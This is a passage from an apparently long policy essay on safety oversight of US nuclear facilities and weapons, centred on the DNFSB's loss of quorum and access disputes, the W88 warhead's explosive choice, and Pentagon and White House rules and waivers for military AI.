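The board needs three members for a quorum and has often struggled to keep that many. It lost its quorum in October 2023, under President Joe Biden, according to the DNFSB's *Press Releases*. The chair, Joyce Connery, retired in early 2025, leaving two members. When the acting chairman, Thomas Summers, finished his term that October, only Patricia Lee remained, and her term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025).

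Congress contributed to the problem. Its defence act for 2020 strengthened the board's right to information but also barred members in most cases from staying on after their terms, as GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes. Summers could have stayed if that had preserved a quorum, but the board had already lost its quorum. A president can therefore disable the board by making no nominations, without dismissing anyone or changing the law.

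The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Washington state, reported in October 2025 that the board loses its power to issue formal recommendations after a year without a quorum. Before he left, Summers delegated some powers to the board's senior officials, including the power to require reports from the Department, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 40*. The board's engineers still inspect sites, but it can no longer issue recommendations that the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject.

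### The dispute over access

The law requires the secretary to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, staff and information it considers necessary. In May 2018 the Department issued an order that sharply limited the board's access to the Department's contractors, Defense Daily reported. Congress responded in the defence act for 2020 by narrowing the grounds on which the secretary may refuse access. The two agencies signed an agreement in 2022 on how to work together. In July 2025 the board, which then had two members, told Congress in a letter of a few lines that it had no refusals to report (DNFSB, 2025).

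On 10 March 2026 two senior Department officials, James McConnell and Greg Sosson, sent the field offices a memorandum containing new instructions and the Department's fullest defence. They argue that the board is an adviser, while the secretary is responsible for a wider range of plants and must keep control of all decisions. They also write that field offices had complained of board staff asking for more than the law allows, but give no examples. They tell the offices to withhold drafts of new safety rules, to keep the board out of matters concerning the safety of the weapons themselves, and to send any doubtful request to headquarters before answering it.

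The board replied in a letter of 29 April to Energy Secretary Chris Wright, with the memorandum attached. According to DNFSB (2026), the law lets the secretary refuse access only to a person who lacks the right clearance or has no need for the information, and it does not let him decide what the board needs. The board also pointed out that Congress had settled the question of drafts in 2020, when it forbade the board to publish "deliberative process information", a ban that would make little sense if the board had no right to see the drafts. The law excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the board's functions, but its next sentence gives the board access to any weapons information it needs for its other work.

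The board has the stronger legal argument. The Department took much the same position in 2018, and Congress changed the law in response. The Department is right that the board cannot give orders, but every refusal in the letter concerned a request to read documents or listen to meetings.

The board's staff had asked for 33 documents to review the electrical testers that technicians use on nuclear explosives at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. A fault in a tester could send stray current into a weapon. On 11 March, the day after the memorandum, the Department's nuclear weapons agency paused its cooperation while it considered whether the board had the authority to conduct the review.

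The situation had worsened by the summer. In its July report to Congress (DNFSB 2026), the board counted eight explicit refusals in six months and called the problems with access the most significant in its history. One refusal concerned two facilities at Pantex that the Department had permanently excused from its basic rules on safety analysis. The Department calls these decisions exemptions, but they are really waivers, because each covers a single facility. When the board asked for the technical reviews behind them, the weapons agency answered that the reviews were for internal purposes only. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the official who signed the waivers had a sound estimate of the risk.

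The public also sees less, because the board has stopped posting its inspectors' routine reports while it works with the Department to review sensitive documents, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. Some caution is understandable at plants that handle warheads, but the board had published such reports for years. Neugeboren (2026) reported in late November that the restrictions at the Nevada nuclear site were still in force, in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*.

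### Reactors for data centres, and new safety rules

The Department has been rewriting the rules at the same time. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear energy. One classed AI data centres at Energy Department sites as critical defence facilities and called for an advanced reactor to power such sites within 30 months. Another set a goal of three new test reactors sustaining a chain reaction by 4 July 2026, the 250th anniversary of American independence. Private companies build these reactors, but the Department approves them without an NRC licence. The DNFSB has no role unless a reactor counts as a defence facility. The Department is therefore both promoting these reactors and judging their safety, as the Atomic Energy Commission once did.

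One of the papers that the board requested but did not receive was a memorandum from the energy secretary on removing the ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") principle from all the Department's rules. Under ALARA, an employer must keep reducing workers' radiation doses below the legal limit for as long as the effort is reasonable. The principle rests on the assumption, also used to estimate deaths from Windscale, that even very small doses do proportional harm. People who doubt this assumption see ALARA as an open-ended expense. They may be right, but the Department should want an independent opinion on such a question, and it had stopped using the system through which its own experts and the board commented on draft rules.

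On 13 August 2026 the Department announced the results of a wider programme, Project Velocity, which revised 46 directives for its laboratories and weapons plants and cancelled four others. Its stated aim is to judge contractors on their performance instead of whether they follow procedures. This aim has some merit, since long procedures can take up engineers' time without making anyone safer. In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published on 20 November, senators asked the Department's inspector general to investigate. They object that the changes weaken protections and end standardized reporting of incidents and injuries, and they want to know whether contractors helped write the new rules. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) goes further, describing weaker regulation as the programme's apparent purpose.

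The senators' most damaging point is about reporting. Serious nuclear accidents are so rare that a contractor can go decades without one while its safety gets worse. An agency therefore has to judge performance by small incidents, and it can compare them across sites only if everyone reports them in the same way.

The Department's test reactor programme, which is separate from Project Velocity, produced its first chain reaction in November 2025, when Valar Atomics, a participating company, tested a core at very low power with a government laboratory in Nevada. In October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets companies reuse test data from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects when they apply for a commercial licence, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, fear that classified data and looser military standards will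 bypass independent review. The NRC says that it will still evaluate every application itself and that its safety requirements have not changed. Reusing good data is sensible and could spare companies from repeating expensive tests, but the NRC will have to evaluate applications with fewer experienced people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had been losing its most senior staff, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts.

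The claim of urgency should also be tested, as the tritium shortage was. A small test reactor adds almost nothing to the electricity supply, whether it starts in July or the following spring, although data centres may well need much more electricity and the government has a real interest in a secure supply for its own. For tritium, the Department could at least have stated the effect of each month of delay.

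## The W88 warhead, where a military requirement prevailed over safety advice

The plutonium and tritium from Hanford and Savannah River went into warheads, whose designers also faced a conflict between performance and safety. A nuclear weapon must always explode when the president orders it to and never otherwise, but meeting one requirement can make the other harder to meet. A switch that blocks stray current may fail to close in wartime. A missile that can fire within minutes has its warheads attached, so a fire or a fall can damage them. Designers also want as much power as possible from each pound of explosive, but more powerful explosives tend to go off more easily by accident.

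In 1983 the US government chose a conventional explosive for the W88, a warhead for the Navy's Trident II submarine missile, although a much safer one existed. The safer explosive would have reduced the missile's range, its yield or the number of warheads it could carry. After an expert panel questioned the choice in 1990, the government kept the design but changed how crews load the missiles.

### The standards of 1968

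Nuclear weapons have numerical limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion, and military AI has nothing comparable. Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon committee that dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, set the limits in 1968, and the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reproduces them. The chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal storage and operation, or one in a million per accident in an abnormal environment such as a crash or a fire.

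Walske's other limit applies when a warhead's high explosive detonates at a single point. In the first stage of most warheads, a shell of high explosive surrounds a plutonium core, called the pit, and must squeeze it evenly to produce the full nuclear yield. A bullet or flying fragment would probably set off the shell at only one point. If that happens, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of 4 pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. The warhead must meet this limit, known as one-point safety, through the design of its nuclear parts alone, without a separate safety device.

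Even if all 23,200 warheads in the 1988 stockpile had met the first limit, the chance of at least one exploding in normal conditions during its lifetime would have been about 1 in 43,000. Many older warheads did not meet the standards.

Nobody can put a warhead through a million accidents, so engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, broke the problem into parts they could test. In 1972 they developed a system that encloses the firing circuits in a barrier against stray electricity. Current can enter only through two switches called strong links. One closes when it receives a code from the operator, and the other when it senses the motion of a real flight. Tests suggested that each would wrongly let current through in fewer than one accident in a thousand, so if the two fail independently, the combined chance is

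1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

A fierce fire might damage both switches at once, which would undermine the assumption that they fail independently. The engineers therefore added a weak link, a part that the warhead needs to detonate and that fails at a lower temperature than the strong links.

Walske's limits covered only nuclear explosions. In 1990 there was still no numerical limit on the chance that an accident would scatter plutonium, which was the more likely danger.

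### A safer explosive that weighs more

If a warhead's high explosive detonates without a nuclear explosion, it turns much of the plutonium into dust fine enough to lodge in the lungs. Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) estimated in *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, an extract from their report to the House committee, that the dust could contaminate about 100 square kilometres downwind. A fire that burned the plutonium without a detonation would contaminate about one square kilometre.

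Insensitive high explosive, which entered the stockpile in 1979, makes such a detonation much less likely. Conventional explosive can detonate on impact at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive kind needs at least 1,200. But insensitive explosive holds only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs about 50% more of it by weight to get the same energy, which makes the warhead heavier and wider.

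The Senate Armed Services Committee recommended in 1978 that all future nuclear weapons use insensitive explosive. In 1983 the Defense and Energy Departments agreed to use it in new weapons unless the design or military requirements made conventional explosive necessary.

### What the Navy asked for

The Navy wanted the Trident II to destroy Soviet missile silos and buried command posts, which its earlier missiles could not do. *Nuclear weapons safety* (Harvey and Michalowski, 1994) examines the system in detail. The missile had to carry eight heavy warheads as far as the Trident I carried eight light ones, about 7,600 kilometres, because long range gave the submarine more ocean to hide in. The W88 has an estimated yield of 475 kilotons, compared with 100 for the older warhead. The larger missile also had to fit the launch tubes of an existing submarine.

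The designers saved length by letting the missile's third-stage motor stick up through the platform that carries the warheads. The warheads therefore stand in a ring around the motor, which would drive fragments into their sides if it exploded. On the Air Force's land-based missiles, which have more room, the warheads sit above the motor with structure between them.

The designers also chose a more energetic propellant, class 1.1, for all three stages. Class 1.3, the main alternative, catches fire about as easily but is very hard to detonate. According to figures from Drell and colleagues, class 1.1 is nearly as sensitive as the conventional explosive beside it.

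| | Conventional explosive | Insensitive explosive | Class 1.1 propellant | Class 1.3 propellant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest charge that detonates it, ounces | about 0.001 | more than 4 | about 0.001 | more than 350 |
| Shock that detonates it, kilobars | 20 | 90 | 30 | no known threshold |
| Performance | energy per pound = 1 | about 0.67 | specific impulse 270 seconds | specific impulse 260 seconds |

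Specific impulse measures how much thrust a rocket gets from its propellant. Class 1.1 propellant's 4% advantage in specific impulse added 100 to 150 nautical miles of range when used in the third stage, less than 4% of the maximum range.

According to the panel, the Navy could have used insensitive explosive by accepting a modest cut in the yield of each warhead, losing perhaps 10% of the range, or carrying seven warheads instead of eight. Harvey and Michalowski report that the weapons laboratories could not meet the Defense Department's size and weight limits at the required yield with insensitive explosive, so the W88 received an exception to the new policy, in effect a waiver.

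Besides their military argument, the officials who chose the W88's explosive judged that insensitive explosive would make almost no difference to safety, because the Navy handled its missiles at isolated bases and then took them to sea. But one of the two Trident bases is near Seattle, and the other is about 55 kilometres from Jacksonville, Florida.

### The Drell panel

The Energy Department began finding problems in 1988. The Los Angeles Times (May 1990) reported fears that an accident while loading a missile could devastate nearby towns. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney answered that the W88 was "a safe weapon when properly and safely deployed" and met all current standards. He was probably right about the standards, but they set no limit on the chance that an accident would scatter plutonium.

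The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists for an independent review: Sidney Drell of Stanford, who chaired the panel; John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory; and Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate at Berkeley. All three had advised the government for years, so they had clearance and knew the subject, but none was responsible for delivering the missile.

Their report, published in December 1990, drew on three-dimensional computer calculations that had become possible in the previous three years. Weapons designers had previously used two-dimensional models to predict how an accident might set off a warhead. The new calculations showed that these predictions were sometimes misleading, and that for some warheads the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation was greater than the laboratories had believed. The panel put its analysis of particular weapons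 in a classified section.

The panel publicly warned that if a crew dropped a Trident II missile while loading it, the third-stage motor might detonate and throw fragments into several warheads. The fragments could strike the explosive at several points at once, whereas the one-point test covers only one. This could scatter plutonium or possibly cause a small nuclear explosion. To judge the risk, an assessor would need to know how likely the motor was to detonate and how likely it was to then set off a warhead. The panel found that the data for a credible analysis were missing.

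W88 production had already stopped because Rocky Flats, which made the plutonium pits, was shut. The panel asked for a quick policy review of whether to resume production of the existing design or use the pause to redesign the system. It did not tell the government to scrap the W88. A safer version would have at least insensitive explosive, a third stage with class 1.3 propellant, and a fire-resistant pit, which has a shell to hold molten plutonium in a fuel fire. The panel also pointed out that arms treaties would probably reduce the number of warheads on each missile. With a lighter load, even the safer version could fly farther than the existing one.

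The panel also criticised the review system. According to the House Armed Services Committee report, the armed service that would use a weapon always chaired the two main groups concerned with its safety, and most of their members reported to that service. An officer who raised a costly objection might therefore harm his career. The panel proposed "red teams" from outside each weapon's development team, which could take unresolved disputes to the secretaries of defense and energy. In any dispute, the weapon's supporters would have to show that it was safe.

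### Why the design stayed

The Navy soon adopted a simpler remedy. Crews had been lowering missiles into the submarine with the warheads attached. For the Trident II, they began lowering the missile first and then fitting the warheads one by one inside a protective enclosure over the open launch tube. A crane can no longer drop a missile with warheads on it, but the fitted warheads still surround a motor that can detonate, even when the submarine is in port.

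A redesign would have been much more expensive. Harvey and Michalowski studied seven options and estimated that they would cost $1.8 billion to $5 billion and cause delays of two to five years, according to the Stanford University News Service. They favoured developing safer warheads quickly, before a possible ban on nuclear tests in 1996. They found that changing the third-stage propellant would shrink the submarine's patrol area by 8% to 13%, but removing one of the eight warheads would restore the lost range.

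The government decided against all of this. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Mello, 1995), a paper for a group critical of the weapons laboratories, collects the officials' testimony. Robert Barker, the Pentagon's senior official for nuclear weapons, told the Senate in March 1992 that a review had found too little evidence to justify changing either the warheads or the propellant on any ballistic missile. In May 1993 John Deutch, another senior defence official, told a House panel that insensitive explosive for the W88 would not be worth its cost of more than $3 billion. That was about $8 million for each of the 384 warheads the Navy had on its submarines in 1991. A few days later Rear Admiral John Mitchell, who ran the Navy's missile programme, said there would be "no gain in safety".

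Mitchell's claim is hard to believe, since an explosive that is harder to detonate must help in some accidents. Deutch's argument is better because he accepts that the change might have some benefit but considers it too small to justify the price.

The end of US nuclear testing in 1992 further complicated the decision, because a warhead with a different explosive would have been largely a new design. Mello cites an estimate by Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, that it would need about six tests. Drell himself later argued, with the Sandia engineer Robert Peurifoy, that the country should not alter the nuclear parts of its warheads under a test ban, and that a strong agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons would do more for safety. They noted that the Navy could still reduce the danger by shielding the motor, changing its propellant, or leaving out the third stage and carrying four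 warheads. None of these changes needed a nuclear test, so the decision to keep the propellant is harder to defend than the decision to keep the explosive.

### The older bombs and the SRAM

Peurifoy had spent much of his career on a different safety problem: many bombs in service predated the strong and weak links. He took charge of weapon development at Sandia in 1973, read the classified reports on every major nuclear weapons accident, and concluded that the country had been lucky. He and his colleagues pressed the government to retrofit or retire the older bombs.

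They took years to get results. The new safety system first appeared in a new bomb in 1977. A presidential group that reviewed the weapons programme in 1985 found it "distressing" that the government had identified ways to improve older weapons in 1973 but only began modifying them in 1984. The improvement programme had a limited budget and gave priority to building new weapons. In 1990 only about half of the stockpile had the new system.

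The SRAM, a short-range missile that bombers carried, worried the engineers most. Bombers on alert stood near runways armed with it, and from 1974 there were repeated warnings about the danger. An engine fire during a drill or a crash by another aircraft could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. On 8 June 1990, after the concerns had become public, Cheney took the missiles off the alert bombers. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert.

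Peurifoy and his colleagues were asking for less than the critics of the W88. Drell and colleagues describe the electrical safety system as "relatively simple and inexpensive", and it barely reduced a weapon's yield or range. The government still took more than a decade to begin installing it in old weapons. The SRAM decision did reduce readiness, but the Cold War was ending and newspapers had reported the problem. Sandia's engineers had by then been making much the same technical case for 16 years.

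### The refurbished W88

The government had another chance to change the explosive when the W88, which entered the stockpile in late 1988, needed new parts. *W88 Alteration 370*, a fact sheet from NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, describes a programme that replaces the warhead's arming, fuzing and firing assembly. The programme also replaces the high explosive, again with the conventional kind. Sandia National Laboratories' *With redesigned ‘brains,’ W88 nuclear warhead reaches milestone* describes a test in which engineers dropped the warhead's re-entry body onto concrete to imitate a crane accident.

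The first refurbished warhead was ready in July 2021. By then weight was a smaller obstacle than in 1983, because the missiles usually carry fewer warheads than they can hold, according to TWZ's *First improved W88 nuclear warhead for Navy's Trident missiles*. The Navy might have accepted a heavier warhead, but no one could have confirmed with a nuclear test that it worked.

### A risk nobody could measure

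No W88 has exploded by accident or scattered its plutonium. Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, called the nuclear safety record of American weapons over 45 years "perfect". Yet that record is very weak evidence that the weapons meet a standard of one in a million. Mello counts 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. If the accidents were independent and equally dangerous, this would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance of nuclear explosion above about 9% per accident. Ruling out a chance above one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion.

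The record on plutonium is worse. In two of the 32 accidents, bomber crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, the explosive went off and scattered plutonium. The crashes show that such an accident can happen, but they are a poor guide to the risk from a warhead on a submarine because those bombs were on aircraft.

*Nuclear Weapons Safety and Trident*, a Stanford study, concluded that nobody could reliably calculate the probability of a serious accident. Officials could still ask how high it would have to be to justify the cost of a fix. The 18 planned Trident submarines cost about $23 billion in all, or $1.3 billion each. If a bad accident shut down the programme and, with the clean-up, cost $30 billion, a $3 billion redesign that removed the whole risk would pay for itself if the chance of such an accident over the warheads' remaining service was above 10%. After the Navy changed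 its loading procedure, few experts would have put the chance that high. This calculation leaves out deaths. For a release of 10 kilograms of plutonium, Harvey and Michalowski estimated between 20 and 3,000 extra cancer deaths over 30 years. Counting 3,000 deaths as another $30 billion would lower the threshold to 5%.

The decision of 1992–93 was fairly close to an open acceptance of risk. Independent experts had described the danger in public, officials had examined it, and some of those officials told Congress under their own names why they would not pay to reduce it further. The decision's main weakness is that the officials' review relied on a lack of evidence for change, when the panel had asked for evidence that the system was safe.

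The 1983 decision was less sound. The officials had a real military reason and knew how much the alternatives would reduce the missile's capability. They could not have foreseen the end of the Cold War, and the three-dimensional models did not yet exist. But they dismissed the safety gain as insignificant without data to support that judgement, and the review system gave the Navy, their customer, a leading role. Giving up one warhead in eight at the design stage in 1983 would have been much cheaper than rebuilding the weapon ten years later. People living near the two bases learned of the choice only in 1990, when the warheads were already in service.

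## Exemptions and waivers in the rules for national security AI

The W88 warhead got its conventional explosive through an exception to a policy that two government departments had written for themselves. The executive branch also wrote most American rules on military AI, so it can waive, narrow or replace them, usually without asking Congress or a court. Statutes and treaties bind officials more tightly, but few mention AI, and the main civilian rules on AI exclude military systems.

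### Sonar and whales in the Supreme Court

The leading American case weighing a military need against an unfinished assessment is *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). An environmental group wanted to restrict the Navy's sonar training exercises off southern California until the Navy had fully studied their effects on whales and dolphins. The sonar sends out loud pulses and picks up the echoes, which is how the Navy finds quiet diesel-electric submarines.

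Federal agencies must write an environmental impact statement, a detailed study, before taking any major action that will significantly affect the environment. The Navy had written only a shorter assessment. It predicted about 170,000 disturbances of marine mammals' behaviour during the exercises planned for 2007 to 2009, but concluded that the effects were not significant and that it therefore didn't need a full statement. A district court thought the group would probably win on this point. The court let the exercises continue under restrictions, two of which the Navy fought. These would have required crews to switch off the sonar when a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, and to reduce the sonar's power in water conditions that carry sound unusually far.

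The executive branch then tried to remove the legal basis for the order. President George W. Bush exempted the exercises from a coastal protection law. The White House's environmental council let the Navy follow "alternative arrangements" because it considered it an emergency that the judge's restrictions might prevent the Navy from training properly.

The Supreme Court lifted the two restrictions. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that anyone who asks a court to halt something while a case is pending must show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour a halt. He decided the case on the balance of hardships and the public interest. Senior officers had testified that the restrictions would spoil realistic training, and Roberts thought the lower courts had given their judgement too little weight.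 He added that military interests "do not always trump other considerations". Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, partly because the Navy planned to finish its full statement only as the exercises ended, too late to affect them.

The Court refused to restrict the training in the meantime, but it did not hold that the Navy could lawfully skip the statement. For a programme that moves faster than a lawsuit, the refusal has much the same effect as such a holding.

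The environmental group could at least sue, because a statute required the study, but no comparable American statute lets outsiders challenge an untested military AI system. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Donald Trump's order on military and intelligence AI, ends with a clause that denies anyone a right to enforce it in court, so officials have to follow such rules only as far as their superiors insist.

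### Which autonomous weapons need senior review

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on weapons that choose their own targets. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A weapon counts as autonomous even if a human supervisor can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although software may have found and ranked them.

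Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the directive, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Instead, the directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

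Before development, the officials must verify that:

- the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force";
- the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its operators intend, or else stop or ask for instructions;
- the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and minimises failures;
- plans exist for realistic testing, and lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

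The second review requires more than plans. Officials must verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures, and have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Operators must have adequate training and clear procedures for switching it off. Someone must be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures, and lawyers must have finished their review.

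None of these requirements sets a numerical limit. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the officials decide what is acceptable. Walske's limit of one in a million gave warhead designers a fixed standard that a design could fail. Such a limit would be harder to set for a weapon whose surroundings change from battle to battle, but without one, officials can lower the standard without rewriting the rules.

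Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are supervised weapons that shoot at incoming missiles and other objects to defend bases, crewed ships or drones. Exempting them is sensible, since a ship's defensive gun may have only seconds to react, and the ordinary testing rules still apply. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or software that is not itself a weapon.

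The exclusion of software matters more as AI takes over work that intelligence staff used to do. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Under the 2023 text, a program that proposes targets needs no senior review if an officer approves each target, even if the officer spends only a few seconds on each.

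### The waiver for urgent military need

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The armed service that wants the weapon cannot ask directly, which is a useful check. But the directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require the deputy secretary to record an estimate of the risk. The military's system safety standard still applies, so officials at a lower level may have accepted particular hazards in writing.

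The waiver covers only the senior review. The directive still requires a weapon with a waiver to undergo a legal review and realistic tests, including a search for unexpected behaviour, and to comply with the law of war. However, the three officials no longer check that it has met these requirements. The service that wants the weapon is responsible for testing it, and the Pentagon's independent test office oversees only some programmes.

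Congress has asked to be notified of these waivers. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, describes a section headed "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09". The section amends an earlier law on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Legislators can ask for the reasons for a waiver and withhold money from the weapon, but notice does not let them block the waiver.

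Officials need no waiver to ignore non-binding guidance, such as the Pentagon's 2021 memorandum setting out six tenets for responsible AI, including oversight, verification and continuous monitoring. GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and reported in October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten is a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But the office that teaches the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts, and GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

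### An unpublished targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what American forces fire at. The document is not classified, but the Pentagon has not released it. Bloomberg News reviewed a copy, and NDTV published Bloomberg's report in June.

The new revision, which replaces one from September 2024, has a chapter on the future of targeting. It says a human currently initiates each action and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". But it warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide any.

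A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the Department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This may be true of today's systems without contradicting a doctrine about future ones.

The doctrine does not waive Directive 3000.09. A weapon whose AI starts an attack while a human watches is autonomous under the 2023 definition, so the senior officials must approve it twice unless it belongs to an exempt class. The doctrine will probably encourage planners to ask for such weapons, which would increase pressure to shorten the review.

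### The update that was due in September

On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. By early December no new version was publicly known. Hegseth may have missed the deadline, or he may have issued a text that the Department has not released. The update's changes are therefore unknown, and the 2023 version is still the latest public one.

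Trump's order reveals little about what the updated policy will contain. The update must take account of rapid progress in AI, respect the chain of command and fit a policy that calls for both faster adoption and reliable systems. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring warned its clients that the change could be radical. In a letter of 12 June, Gallego (2026), a senator from Arizona, asked Hegseth how he would limit the danger if the revision shortened testing or reduced human judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes Gallego's warning that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm.

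A revision could also tighten the rules. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) wants clearer definitions because people disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. A Senate panel has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress enacts them, the Pentagon will not be able to rewrite them as it can a directive.

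Hegseth has acted faster to get weapons to units. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes his 28 September 2026 order on defences against drones. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and a service may not repeat another's safety review unless a material change creates new risk. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals while the longer paperwork continues.

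Much of this is reasonable. Drones kill soldiers who are waiting for a defence against them, and an official who ignores the harm caused by delay will test for too long. Sharing results also avoids waste, although someone must judge whether the second service plans to use the system in the same way. The rule on refusals is more worrying. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, which gives a busy reviewer a reason to approve requests unless approvals require as much explanation.

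Two days later Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should be able to begin operations by 1 October 2027. The plan depends on new powers from Congress, but if Congress does not act, the organisers expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has. The milestones Vincent lists cover the commander, careers in robotics and purchasing powers, but not the delayed directive on which weapons need review.

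### What Biden's framework prohibited

President Joe Biden set government-wide rules for AI in national security in October 2024 with an order commonly called NSM-25. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* lists the order among the documents its editors consider especially important. Most of the detailed rules were in a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*.

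The framework banned some uses of AI outright. Agencies could not use it to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They could not remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They also could not rely on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people.

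For other "high-impact" uses, the framework required a written assessment of risks and benefits, tests in realistic conditions, monitoring after deployment and training for operators. Agencies also had to keep an inventory of these uses. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a minimum practice, but not a ban, after finding in writing that following the practice would increase overall risk or seriously impede the agency's work. The officer had to base this finding on a risk assessment of the particular system and report waivers to the agency's leaders and the president's national security adviser.

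The waiver process came close to an open acceptance of risk, because an official needed an assessment before skipping a requirement. But it still left the agencies a lot of discretion. The officer who could grant a waiver was also supposed to promote the use of AI, and the American Civil Liberties Union objected that national security agencies would be policing themselves.

### What NSPM-11 requires

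NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026. It gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for national security systems, so the old framework ended before its replacement existed. The new policy should be as consistent as possible with the rules for civilian agencies, "to the extent appropriate". A classified annex was due at the same time, and outsiders may never learn whether it contains exceptions.

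Agencies must ensure that all the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The rules define a system as robust if it keeps working outside the conditions its makers planned for, and as controllable if people can monitor and correct it.

Agencies must apply "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The stated aims are confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability, which mainly concern whether a system works and whether an enemy can break into it. They do not include preventing harm from a system that works as its makers intended, although the memorandum's opening paragraph mentions minimising harm to civilians and another section protects civil liberties.

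The memorandum sets no pass mark and names no independent reviewer. Hegseth and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to propose standard test methods, with Hegseth acting through the director of the National Security Agency. Two White House officials review the methods before any are published. How strict the testing is will depend on these methods, parts of which may stay secret. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it.

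The only waiver procedure in NSPM-11 concerns suppliers. Agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly show "a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policy. They may grant exceptions of up to a year if national security requires it, and must personally report each one to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The 2023 directive sets no time limit or reporting duty for a deputy secretary who waives the review of an autonomous weapon, though Congress has since asked to be notified.

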